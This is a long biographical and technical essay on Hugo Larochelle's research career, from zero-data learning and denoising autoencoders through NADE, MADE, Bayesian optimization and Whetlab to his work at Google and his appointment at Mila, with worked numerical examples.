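# Hugo Larochelle: his career and public views on AI

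## Doctorate with Bengio and postdoc with Hinton, to 2011

Hugo Larochelle is a Canadian computer scientist who works on deep learning. Since September 2025 he has been scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal, which accepted it in March 2009. According to Google Research's profile page *Hugo Larochelle*, he was a postdoctoral fellow with Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto from 2009 to 2011. He became a professor at the Université de Sherbrooke in 2011, co-founded the start-up Whetlab, and joined Twitter as a research scientist after Twitter bought Whetlab in 2015. In November 2016 he opened the Montreal office of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research units, and he led research there through Google Brain's merger with DeepMind in April 2023, as Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Mila’s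 Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*. At Mila he succeeded Bengio, who had launched the non-profit AI safety laboratory LawZero three months earlier.

### Neural networks in the early 2000s

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training a network means feeding it examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. Deep learning means training networks with many layers so that they learn useful features from data, without anyone having to design those features by hand.

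This was an unfashionable subject when Larochelle took it up. Neural networks had been popular in the 1980s but then lost ground to kernel methods, which classify a new example by its similarity to stored training examples. The best known is the support vector machine (SVM). In his thesis, *Étude de techniques d’apprentissage non-supervisé pour l’amélioration de l’entraînement supervisé*, Larochelle (2008) explains that kernel methods gained ground because they were often more stable and easier to use, and usually at least as accurate. Deep networks were also hard to train because training that started from random weights tended to end in poor solutions. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* that until recently it had not been clear how to train them at all.

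Bengio and Hinton were among the minority who kept working on neural networks. Bengio ran a university laboratory in Montreal that later grew into Mila, an institute with close to 2,000 researchers and professionals by its own count. Hinton led the Toronto group. He had studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and then earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

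In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below it. A slower procedure then adjusted the whole network. Larochelle was a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory at the time, and most of his thesis extends or tests this method. He told Hemmadi that he and his fellow students had to build their models from scratch.

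### Degrees and thesis

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research's profile *Hugo Larochelle* lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science, all from the Université de Montréal. The years are less certain. *Hugo Larochelle*, a page on the business directory The Org, gives 2001 to 2004 for the bachelor's and 2004 to 2009 for the doctorate, which leaves no separate years for the master's. Larochelle was already working with Bengio on disambiguation in language as an undergraduate, in 2003 and 2004.

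The thesis is about how unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels) can improve the supervised training of neural networks. Its title page is dated December 2008, but the jury accepted it on 18 March 2009, so both years appear in references to it. Hinton was the external examiner on the jury. The thesis collects five papers, one of which introduced the denoising autoencoder. Larochelle left out zero-data learning, a side project that is now probably better known outside the field than the denoising autoencoder.

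### Zero-data learning

A classifier normally needs labelled examples of every class it has to recognise. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, removed that requirement for some of the classes and supplied a description of each one instead. Larochelle had presented the idea two years earlier. The slides, Larochelle, Bengio and Courville's *Generalizing to a zero-data task* (2006), bear the date 17 August 2006 and use a model simple enough to write on one line:

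score = d · (A x)

Here x is the input, such as an image turned into numbers, d is a list of numbers describing a class, and A is a grid of weights found in training. All classes share A, which links features of descriptions to features of inputs. Once A has been learned from the known classes, a description of a new class gives a working classifier for it without further training.

As a toy example, letters could be described by two features, a closed loop and a vertical stem, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. O is (1, −1), L is (−1, 1) and X is (−1, −1). If training on images of these three letters leaves A simply matching loop with loop and stem with stem, P can then be added using only its description, (1, 1), with no images of it. An image with strong signs of a loop (0.9) and a stem (0.8) scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for P, 0.1 for O, −0.1 for L and −1.7 for X, so the model picks P.

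One of the two problems in the 2006 experiments was reading characters from licence plates. In each of four rounds, Larochelle trained the model on between 6 and 38 characters, then tested whether it could tell apart two others it had not seen. He compared a discriminative version, which raises the correct class's score relative to the rest, with a generative version, which uses a class's description to predict what a typical image of it looks like. The generative version did better with few training classes and the discriminative version with many. Adding classes did not reliably help, and he suggested that the model might be overfitting to the training tasks.

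The other problem was drug discovery. The data covered seven proteins and a bank of chemical compounds, with records of which compounds were active against which protein. The model trained on six proteins and then ranked compounds for the seventh from its description alone. The slides don't disclose what the descriptions contained. Larochelle scored the rankings by lift, which compares the share of active compounds near the top of the list with the share in the whole list; a random order scores 100. Five of the seven proteins scored between 153 and 173, and the other two scored 97 and 95, slightly worse than chance. Lift on the proteins used in training was around 220, so for most proteins the description gave a good part of the lift that real data would have given. It is hard to conclude more from only seven proteins. The 2008 paper included the drug problem again and expanded the character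 work to two classification problems.

Mila's *Hugo Larochelle*, the institute's profile of its director, credits this paper with introducing the concept of zero-shot learning, the current name for handling a class or task without training examples. That is a little generous, because the reference list of Wikipedia's *Zero-shot learning* includes another paper from the same 2008 AAAI conference, M. W. Chang's work on "dataless classification", which sorted texts using the meaning of the category names. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, including Hinton, introduced the name in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009). In Larochelle's favour, his slides are older than all of these papers, but even there he wrote only that the problem "hasn't been studied so much". It seems more accurate to call the paper one of the first two formulations of zero-shot learning, and the one that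 predicts a classifier from a description.

A chatbot that sorts complaints by urgency from one written instruction is doing a zero-shot task. Like the system in the 2008 work, it uses a description in place of examples. Larochelle and colleagues ended by imagining an agent that receives the specification of a problem before it tries to solve it. Their methods were very different from a language model's, though. Someone had to prepare their descriptions as vectors, and the training tasks were closely related to the test task. A language model takes the description in ordinary words and can handle a wide range of tasks because it was trained on enormous amounts of text.

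### Denoising autoencoders

The denoising autoencoder grew out of disappointing results with ordinary autoencoders. In 2007 Larochelle, Erhan, Bengio and two others built a set of deliberately difficult image tests: handwritten digits that they rotated or placed on cluttered backgrounds, rectangles to sort into tall and wide, and shapes to sort into convex and non-convex. They compared SVMs with two kinds of deep network. Hinton's deep belief network stacks restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks that learn how probable different inputs are. The Montreal network stacks autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. Autoencoders were more flexible but often less accurate. On digits over photographic backgrounds they misclassified 23.0%, compared with 16.3% for the deep belief network and 22.6% for an SVM.

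Larochelle gives a likely reason in the thesis. An autoencoder with as many hidden units as inputs can succeed by copying each input straight through, and it then learns nothing about the data. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, blocked that route by damaging the input first. Training on one example x goes as follows:

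1. Corrupt. Pick a fixed fraction of the values in x at random and set them to 0, giving a damaged copy x̃.
2. Encode. Compute the hidden layer y = s(W x̃ + b), where W and b are weights and s squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1.
3. Decode. Compute a reconstruction z = s(W′ y + b′).
4. Compare z with the clean x, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₖ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)]

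which is small when z is near 1 wherever x is 1 and near 0 wherever x is 0. Take four pixels, x = (1, 0, 1, 1), and suppose that the corruption blanks the third, so the network receives (1, 0, 0, 1). If it outputs (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8), the four pixels contribute 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 0.22, for a loss of 1.06. Nearly half comes from the blanked pixel. Copying cannot bring that part down, because the value is gone from the input. The network has to infer it from the other pixels, and so it has to pick up how pixels go together.

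Once one layer has learned this, its output on clean data becomes the training input for the next. Vincent and colleagues used three layers trained this way as the starting point for ordinary training with labels. They evaluated the resulting networks on the 2007 tests, each of which has 50,000 images. The table gives the percentage of errors.

| Test | SVM (Gaussian kernel) | Deep belief network, 3 layers | Plain autoencoders, 3 layers | Denoising autoencoders, 3 layers |
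|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.03 | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
| Rotated digits | 11.11 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 10.29 |
| Digits, random-pixel background | 14.58 | 6.73 | 11.28 | 10.38 |
| Digits, photographic background | 22.61 | 16.31 | 23.00 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits, photographic background | 55.18 | 47.39 | 51.93 | 44.49 |
| Rectangles | 2.15 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 1.99 |
| Rectangles made of photographs | 24.04 | 22.50 | 24.05 | 21.59 |
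| Convex shapes | 19.13 | 18.63 | 18.41 | 19.06 |

The two right-hand columns are the fairest comparison, since the networks differ only in the corruption. Corruption helped a lot where photographs cluttered the background, but it made no difference on rotated digits and was no help on convex shapes. Deep belief networks stayed clearly ahead on random-pixel backgrounds. Without corruption, the weights of many hidden units looked much as they had at random initialisation. With more corruption, the units learned to respond to blobs and pen strokes.

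These were small images, and the 2007 group had already had trouble with larger ones because the biggest models that fit in memory were still too small. In a preliminary trial on photographs of objects, their two kinds of deep network had error rates of 51.6% and 48.0%, compared with 43.6% for an SVM and 43.2% for an ordinary shallow network.

Several people share credit for the denoising idea. Pascal Vincent is the paper's first author, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that LeCun had used autoencoders for denoising in 1987, in his doctoral thesis and in a paper with Gallinari and two others. After publication, someone pointed Larochelle to earlier work by Seung, who had trained a network to restore images with a small rectangle blanked out, and Larochelle added a note on it to his own thesis. He defends the paper's novelty on the narrower ground that Seung was not trying to show that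 denoising gives a deep network a good starting point, which seems fair.

That use has mostly disappeared because researchers found ways to train deep networks without first training them layer by layer. The training task, recovering clean data from a damaged copy, has remained in use. Diffusion image generators learn to remove noise of many different strengths from pictures, and language models such as Google's BERT learned by filling in masked words. Diffusion models also draw on separate work in statistics and physics.

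### Toronto and NADE

In Toronto, Larochelle worked on vision with Hinton. Their 2010 paper, *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, presents a model that receives only a small patch of an image in sharp detail at any time. The model selects a sequence of places to look and combines each glimpse with its location. On their tests, it did at least as well as a model trained on whole images.

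The most influential paper of the postdoc came from a collaboration with Iain Murray of the University of Edinburgh. Larochelle and Murray (2011), in *The Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimator*, started from a defect of the restricted Boltzmann machine. It models data well, but it cannot in practice tell anyone how probable a given image is. That calculation requires a sum over every possible state of the machine, and with more than about 30 hidden units the sum is out of reach. Their alternative, NADE, is an autoregressive model: it predicts each part of the data from the parts before it. It relies on a rule of probability that holds for any data whatever:

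p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

or, in short, p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). For an image of black and white pixels, the model goes through the pixels in a fixed order, gives the chance that each is 1 in view of the earlier ones, and multiplies.

Each factor needs its own small neural network, which sounds expensive. In NADE all of these networks share one set of input weights W. The hidden layer for pixel i is

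hᵢ = s(c + W₁x₁ + … + Wᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁)

and the prediction is p(xᵢ = 1 | earlier pixels) = s(bᵢ + Vᵢ · hᵢ), where c and bᵢ are constants that training sets and Vᵢ holds the output weights for pixel i. The sum inside hᵢ differs from the sum for the previous pixel by a single term, so the program keeps a running total and adds one term per pixel.

This example uses a three-pixel image, (1, 1, 0), and a single hidden unit. All the constants are zero, the input weights are W₁ = 2 and W₂ = −1, and the output weights are V₁ = 1, V₂ = 2 and V₃ = −3.

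| Pixel | Running total | Hidden unit | Chance that the pixel is 1 | Actual value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | s(0) = 0.500 | s(1 × 0.500) = 0.622 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | s(2) = 0.881 | s(2 × 0.881) = 0.853 | 1 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | s(1) = 0.731 | s(−3 × 0.731) = 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |

The product is 0.478, so this model gives the image a probability of about 48%. The image (1, 1, 1) differs only in the last factor and gets 0.622 × 0.853 × 0.100 = 0.053. The two add up to 0.531, which is the probability that the first two pixels are both 1. Probabilities add up in the same way at every step, so those of all eight possible images sum to 1 without the sum that a Boltzmann machine needs, which is too large to compute. For this image, −log p(x) is 0.74, and training lowers the average of this quantity over the training images.

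With D pixels and H hidden units, the number of operations grows as H × D, whereas recomputing every hidden layer from the start would take on the order of H × D². For 784-pixel digit images and the paper's 500 hidden units, these come to roughly 390,000 and 300 million operations.

Larochelle and Murray compared NADE with five other models on eight datasets, including DNA, text and scanned letters. NADE did best on six, tied with a simpler autoregressive model with no hidden layer on one, and lost to that model on the other. They then compared NADE with a full-size Boltzmann machine on images of digits, using average log-likelihood, where closer to zero is better. NADE scored −88.86 and the best Boltzmann machine −86.34, but the second figure is an estimate that may overstate the machine's performance. The arbitrary pixel order mattered little, as scores barely changed across twelve shuffles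 on each of three datasets. The paper received a notable paper award at AISTATS 2011, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, and CIFAR lists the award among Larochelle's honours. The proceedings also printed a two-page response by Bengio, *Discussion of “The Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimator”* (2011).

A chatbot computes the probability of a text with the same product, one word fragment at a time. It is trained on the same kind of loss and generates text by drawing each fragment in turn, as NADE draws pixels. These methods predate NADE. Larochelle and Murray trace autoregressive models with simple predictors to Radford Neal in 1992 and Brendan Frey and colleagues in 1996. They also cite Yoshua and Samy Bengio, who in 2000 had used neural networks for the individual factors, which took more computation, on the order of H × D², and some pruning to prevent overfitting.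 Yoshua Bengio's group was also predicting the next word of a text with a neural network in the same period, a more direct ancestor of the chatbot. Larochelle and Murray added weight sharing, which reduced the computation needed and, it seems, made the approach less prone to overfitting.

Mila writes that Larochelle "helped popularize" neural autoregressive modelling through NADE and a 2015 successor, MADE. This more modest wording fits the history well. NADE had a following. In 2013, Larochelle, Murray and Benigno Uria extended it to real-valued data. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (Uria, Côté and colleagues, 2016) reported competitive results on both binary and real-valued data, and *Enhancing Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimators for Image Reconstruction* (2025) adapted the model fourteen years after the first paper.

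## Sherbrooke professor, Whetlab co-founder and Twitter researcher, 2011 to 2016

In 2011 Larochelle joined the computer science department of the Université de Sherbrooke, east of Montreal. Sources disagree about his rank. Business Insider India called him an assistant professor in June 2015, as did RE•WORK, an events company that interviewed him after he started at Twitter. His later biography on the Google Research page lists him as an associate professor. Most likely he began as an assistant professor and the university promoted him towards the end of his time there. He seems to have kept the post while at Twitter, since RE•WORK lists both jobs.

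CIFAR credits him with Google Faculty Research Awards in 2012 and 2013 and a 2012 Discovery Grant from NSERC, Canada's funding agency for science and engineering. He published with Stanislas Lauly on finding the topics of documents, with Marc-Alexandre Côté on Boltzmann machines, and with Mohammad Havaei and Pierre-Marc Jodoin on locating tumours in brain scans.

He also taught a course on neural networks. His course plan for autumn 2012, *Plan de cours IFT 725*, required students to implement several kinds of network, summarise a research article and reproduce its results. The free course on YouTube grew out of this teaching. It starts with simple networks and how to train them, then covers Boltzmann machines and autoencoders, and ends with applications in vision and language. Years later, in the slides for a shorter tutorial, *Neural Networks*, Larochelle still referred people to the videos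 for details.

CIFAR and Google Research both call the course popular, but neither gives a figure. Its use in other people's teaching is better evidence. Hacettepe University in Turkey, for example, reproduced his notes of 6 September 2012 in its own deep learning slides several years later. His guest lectures also drew viewers, with 24,306 views for his talk on training deep networks and 14,141 for another on distribution estimation in the video archive of the *Deep Learning Summer School, Montreal 2015* (2015).

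### MADE

NADE, his 2011 autoregressive model, computes the probability of an image one pixel at a time. This makes poor use of graphics processors, which are fastest when doing many calculations at once. *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) obtained the same kind of probability from a single pass through an autoencoder. Mathieu Germain was at Sherbrooke, and his co-authors included Larochelle and Iain Murray.

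An ordinary autoencoder cannot supply these probabilities, because each output can depend on the very pixel it is meant to predict. Germain and colleagues removed the offending connections by multiplying their weights by zero. For an image with D pixels, the rules are:

1. Number the pixels from 1 to D, in the order of prediction.
2. Give each hidden unit a random number m between 1 and D − 1.
3. Connect pixel d to a hidden unit only if d ≤ m.
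4. Connect a hidden unit to the output for pixel d only if m < d.

Any remaining path from pixel d to the output for pixel d′ goes through a hidden unit numbered m, where d ≤ m < d′, so d always comes before d′. With three pixels and two hidden units numbered 1 and 2, unit 1 receives the first pixel and unit 2 receives the first two. The output for pixel 1 is a constant because no pixel comes before it. The output for pixel 2 may use only unit 1, and the output for pixel 3 may use both units. Networks with more layers need one more rule, that a hidden unit may receive signals only from units in the layer below whose numbers are no higher than its own.

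On images of digits, a one-layer MADE with 8,000 hidden units took about 14 seconds for each pass through the training data, while NADE with only 500 units took about 130. Generating a new image still takes one pass through the network per pixel, because the network needs each pixel before it can predict the next.

Accuracy improved less. With one layer and one set of masks, MADE's average log-likelihood on the digits was −88.40, practically the same as NADE's −88.33. With two layers and predictions averaged over 32 sets of masks, it rose to −86.64. A slower two-layer version of NADE, averaged over 128 pixel orders, still did better at −85.10. MADE was among the best models on four of eight smaller datasets.

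Germain and colleagues say that the one-layer version with a fixed order is the network that Yoshua and Samy Bengio proposed in 2000. They added deeper versions and training on many orders and masks at once. The model is still used as a component. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) builds on it to add fine detail to particle showers in a physics detector. Language models also use masks to hide later words during training, but those masks act on the links between words rather than on the weights.

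### Bayesian optimization

Germain and colleagues chose MADE's learning rate, number of layers and number of masks by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list. Settings like these, which have to be chosen before training starts, are called hyperparameters. Grid search is simple but wasteful, because it ignores the results of earlier trials. Three years before, Larochelle had helped develop an alternative with Jasper Snoek, then at the University of Toronto, and Ryan Adams, then at Harvard. Their method, described in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012), used past results to pick the most promising setting to try next.

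The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untried setting it gives a predicted error μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small close to past trials and larger far from them.
2. Score candidate settings by expected improvement: the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting it as zero whenever it fails to.
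3. Train the network with the highest-scoring setting and measure its error.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

Expected improvement has an exact formula:

EI = σ [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (best error so far − μ) / σ

Here φ is the standard normal bell curve, and Φ(γ) is the area under it to the left of γ, which is also the probability of any improvement. Suppose the best error so far is 20% and there are two candidate settings. Setting A is close to past trials, and setting B is far from them.

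| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error μ | 19% | 21% |
| Uncertainty σ | 1 point | 4 points |
| Probability of improvement | 84% | 40% |
| Expected improvement | 1.08 points | 1.15 points |
| Training time | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Expected improvement per hour | 1.08 | 0.38 |

B has the higher expected improvement even though it will probably be worse than the current best, because it could turn out to be much better. This is how the method avoids searching only around settings already known to be good.

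The last two rows of the table change the choice. A large network can take many times longer to train than a small one, and researchers care more about the time taken than the number of trials. Snoek and colleagues therefore fitted a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of training time and scored settings by expected improvement per second. On a problem of finding patterns in protein data, this version needed more trials than the plain one but found good settings sooner. It used a loose stopping rule early on, which kept the first trials short.

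Snoek and colleagues trace expected improvement to Mockus and colleagues in 1978, and other researchers, including Bengio, had already published related methods for hyperparameters in 2011. The 2012 paper made the approach more dependable. A Gaussian process has its own settings, such as how quickly results change as the hyperparameters vary. Researchers usually picked a single best estimate of these settings, but Snoek and colleagues averaged over many plausible values. They also dropped a common assumption that results vary extremely smoothly. To run several trials at once, they simulated possible outcomes for the unfinished trials and averaged the scores over those outcomes.

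They tested the method on several problems where researchers had chosen the settings by hand or by grid search. One was tuning a program that finds topics in Wikipedia articles. A grid search of 288 combinations took 60 to 120 processor-days, and Bayesian optimization found a better combination in far fewer trials.

The best-known result is on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Alex Krizhevsky, then at Toronto, had carefully tuned a three-layer network for it and reached an error rate of 18%, which matched the best published result without artificially enlarging the training data. Snoek and colleagues used their method to set nine hyperparameters of the same network, including a learning rate a hundred times smaller than Krizhevsky's, and the error on the test images fell to 14.98%. That is a large improvement from changing settings alone. Because Krizhevsky had already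 designed the network, the result is evidence that the method can tune a good design better than an expert, but not that it can replace the expert. The paper remains a standard reference, and the tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) cites it.

### Whetlab

Whetlab came out of this work. According to the Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Machine-learning startup acquired by Twitter* (2015), the office had been helping Adams's team start a company since 2012, and Whetlab formed in March 2014 with a licence to the technology. The team's five members were Adams, Snoek, Larochelle, Kevin Swersky and Alex Wiltschko. "We ended up building this tool for ourselves and it worked surprisingly well," Adams said.

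Whetlab sold the loop as a service. A customer listed the adjustable settings of a program or process, Whetlab suggested a test, the customer ran it and reported the result, and Whetlab suggested another. According to a company description quoted by SiliconANGLE, the process could even be a cooking recipe. This is plausible because the method needs only settings and a measured result. Harvard reported the founders' suggestion that a good software engineer with this tool could outperform machine learning experts. The CIFAR-10 result gives that some support, but experts ran that experiment.

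Four of Whetlab's five founders had studied or worked at the University of Toronto, and trade press has loosely called the founders Toronto alumni. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, for example, says that Larochelle founded Whetlab with "other U of T alumni". Larochelle had been a postdoc at Toronto but has no degree from there. The University of Toronto's *Twitter buys Whetlab, artificial intelligence and machine learning startup* also counts Adams and Snoek as alumni and describes both as former postdocs of Hinton's, while Swersky was still a doctoral student. The fifth founder, Wiltschko, was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School.

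Twitter announced its purchase of Whetlab on 17 June 2015, 15 months after the company formed, and did not disclose the price. Twitter had already bought one machine learning company, Madbits, in July 2014. All five members of the Whetlab team were to join Twitter. Whetlab's service was still in a closed trial, and the company shut it down on 15 July. Users could export their data, as TechCentral.ie's *Twitter acquires machine learning start-up Whetlab* reported, but the company took no new customers. Whetlab said its technology would speed up Twitter's internal machine learning.

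### Twitter Cortex and few-shot learning

Larochelle became a research scientist at Twitter Cortex, a group of engineers, data scientists and researchers. He told RE•WORK that the group's aim was to build a single representation of everything on Twitter, including text, images, videos and what users did with them. In practice this meant identifying the topics of tweets, sorting videos by interest, writing short descriptions of images and predicting which posts people would engage with. The group released some of its software, including Torch Autograd, a library for building deep learning models quickly.

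In the same interview he called deep learning's dependence on large amounts of labelled data a stubborn barrier. He thought researchers were neglecting meta-learning, the study of algorithms that learn how to learn, probably because it was hard. His own attempt at it was a paper with Sachin Ravi, *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (2017), in which they trained one network to train another. Few-shot learning means learning a new class or task from a handful of examples.

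Ordinary training changes each weight θ by a rule that someone has fixed in advance:

new θ = θ − α g

where g is the gradient (how fast the error rises as θ increases) and α is the learning rate. This usually takes many small steps and a lot of data. Ravi and Larochelle replaced it with

new θ = f θ − i g

and had a second network choose f and i afresh at every step, using the current error and gradient. With f = 1 and i = α this is the ordinary rule again. An f below 1 shrinks the old weight, which can help when training has got stuck. The second network was an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, so it could take earlier steps into account. It also learned a good starting value for each θ.

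Larochelle's later slides, *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning* (2018), give the clearest account of the test design. In the hardest version, each task supplies one labelled picture from each of five classes, plus a few other pictures of the same classes for evaluation. The first network trains on the five labelled pictures, and the second network learns to reduce the first's errors on the evaluation pictures. After many such tasks, the final test uses classes that appeared in none of them.

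On mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method classified 43.4% of pictures correctly after one example per class and 60.6% after five. Guessing would give 20%. Matching networks, a rival method that compares each new picture with the labelled ones, scored 43.6% and 55.3%. Ravi and Larochelle called their method "competitive", which is fair because it was no better with one example but clearly better with five. The dataset may have mattered more than the method. Weights & Biases' *Intro to Meta-Learning* directs readers to this paper for mini-ImageNet, while a simpler method soon worked well using a learned starting point and ordinary gradient steps, without a second network.

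Today, few-shot learning usually means putting a few examples into a language model's prompt without changing its weights. Larochelle also uses it this way in a recent paper listed by Mila, in which language models imitate expert forecasters. Examples of the experts' work brought the models' forecasts closer to the experts' own than instructions did.

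## Google's Montreal lab and his public research roles, 2016 to 2025

Google announced on 21 November 2016 that it was starting an AI research group in its Montreal office. Vanian (2016) reported in *Google Adds More Brainpower to Artificial Intelligence Research Unit in Canada* that the group would be part of Google Brain, based in Mountain View, California. Larochelle moved back from Boston to lead the Montreal group. In the same announcement, Google (2016) promised Bengio's institute C$4.5 million over three years. The money renewed an existing award to Bengio and supported seven other professors, including Pascal Vincent, the first author of the denoising autoencoder paper.

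Mila rightly called Larochelle's return "reverse brain-drain", but the new industrial labs also hired from nearby universities. By December 2018, four of the seven professors held company jobs alongside their university posts: Vincent and Joelle Pineau at Facebook, Doina Precup at DeepMind and Christopher Pal at the start-up Element AI.

### The Montreal office

Larochelle has consistently attributed Google's choice of Montreal to the city's concentration of AI experts. In December 2023 he told AFP, in a story printed by Dawn (2023), that this concentration was "greater than anywhere else in the world". Google made a narrower claim in 2016 that is easier to defend. It counted more than 150 deep learning researchers, including students, at the Université de Montréal and McGill, and called this the greatest academic concentration in the world. If company researchers are included, Silicon Valley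 is a strong rival.

In an earlier interview with Radio Canada International (2017), he attributed the concentration largely to Bengio, who had been "adamant about staying here and not going to industry". Bengio's laboratory grew to as many as 200 people, and companies that wanted to hire them had to come to Montreal. Larochelle also took the job because he felt he owed much of his career to the city and wanted new PhDs there to have a chance he had not had, to do industrial research without leaving.

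Within a year, some of Larochelle's former students and colleagues were moving back to join the team. In September 2017 he co-organised the first Montreal AI Symposium, which brought together 300 researchers, students and people from industry. The lab concentrated on basic research, according to 9to5Google's *Google invests in Canada’s AI boom w/ Google Brain Toronto*. Larochelle told BetaKit that he managed independent researchers who pursued several lines of work, and said his role as a leader was to "nudge" people in interesting directions.

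DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google but ran its own research, opened a separate Montreal lab in 2017. MobileSyrup's *Deepmind opens second international lab in Montreal* reported that the lab came with funding for McGill. The parent company therefore had two AI labs in the city until April 2023, when it merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Larochelle kept leading research in Montreal after the merger, and The Gradient Podcast introduced him as head of the Montreal Google DeepMind team.

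Larochelle led the Montreal team, and his job title was research scientist and later principal scientist. The AFP story, which also appeared as eNCA's *Montreal research hub spearheads global AI ethics debate*, called him the scientific director of DeepMind. That seems to be a mistake, since he led one of its teams. He became a scientific director only on 2 September 2025, at Mila. By then he had left Google after almost nine years, and Pique Newsmagazine's *Quebec AI institute Mila names Hugo Larochelle as scientific director* described him that day as the former head of the lab.

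### Research by his teams and his own papers

Hemmadi credits teams that Larochelle led at Google with work on navigation for internet balloons and on birdsong. These balloons drift with the wind and steer by rising or sinking to a height where it blows in a useful direction. Steering them suits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, because a change of height may not help until hours later. Larochelle's role in the balloon work seems to have been managerial, since neither Google Research nor CIFAR lists a paper on it among his publications. He did co-write *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), about a general reinforcement learning technique that stores a program's past experience so that it can train on it again. He also shared a best paper award at a 2019 symposium on reinforcement learning and decision-making.

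His other research from these years includes benchmarks for few-shot learning, which continued his 2017 work with Sachin Ravi, and a method for predicting, without running a computer program, whether it will crash.

He also co-wrote *Identifying birdsong syllables without labelled data*, although this paper may be separate from his Google work. Biologists usually have to label long recordings by hand before a program can learn to pick out the syllables. According to the abstract on Mila's site, the method avoids this by detecting where syllables occur, grouping similar ones to make a template for each kind, and then representing the whole recording as a sequence of templates.

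The last step uses matching pursuit, which finds the template that fits best, subtracts it and repeats the search on what is left. Suppose the templates are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a stretch of sound is (5, 1). The first template fits best, at a strength of 3. Subtracting (3, 3) leaves (2, −2), which is twice the second template. The researchers checked the results against human labels for Bengalese finches and found high performance. The method could also tell individual birds apart among the finches and among great tits.

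*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, which he wrote with Andre Barreto and others, is about how companies train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and the chatbot then trains to get high scores. Usually there is one reward model for everybody. Barreto and colleagues argue that this is a poor design where people disagree, and they give each person h a separate score for an answer x:

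score = wₕ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the model learns from everyone's choices, and wₕ is a short list of weights for one person. The form resembles the zero-data model that Larochelle and colleagues published in 2008, but with a description of a person instead of a class.

For example, suppose the two features are brevity and thoroughness, and answer A has (2, 0) and answer B has (0, 2). One user has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers A is s(score of A − score of B), where s again squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. This gives 88% for the first user and 12% for the second. A single model trained equally on both users' choices would predict 50%, which is wrong for both. To adapt to a third user, the system needs to estimate only two weights, so a few comparisons may be enough. In experiments with language models,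 the method clearly beat standard reward models when the training data contained much disagreement. With less disagreement, it did about as well as the alternatives, but its design was simpler and trained more stably.

### Many-shot learning

CIFAR lists *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) among Larochelle's most relevant publications. R. Agarwal is the first of its 15 authors and Larochelle is the last, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher.

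In-context learning means learning from examples in a prompt, however many there are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs English words with French ones, such as "sea" with "la mer", and ends with "cheese". The model should answer "fromage". It already knows the French word, so the examples only have to show it which task to do, and a handful is enough.

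Hundreds of examples can also give the model information it never had. Suppose a company has sorted 200 products into two tax categories with no guessable pattern. With five of them in the prompt, the model can learn what kind of answer to give, but it has to guess at random for the other 195, so it will be right about 51% of the time across all 200. If it reads the prompt without error, it can reach 87.5% with 150 products in the prompt and 100% with all 200. Real tasks have more pattern than this, so accuracy should rise faster at first and then level off.

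In this respect a long prompt can partly replace ordinary training. Anyone who can write a prompt can use this method, and changing the task takes only a new set of examples. The drawback is the extra computation. A standard language model compares each word fragment with all the earlier ones, so a prompt 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A service running the model can store the results for a fixed set of examples and reuse them for later questions, but the stored data takes up memory.

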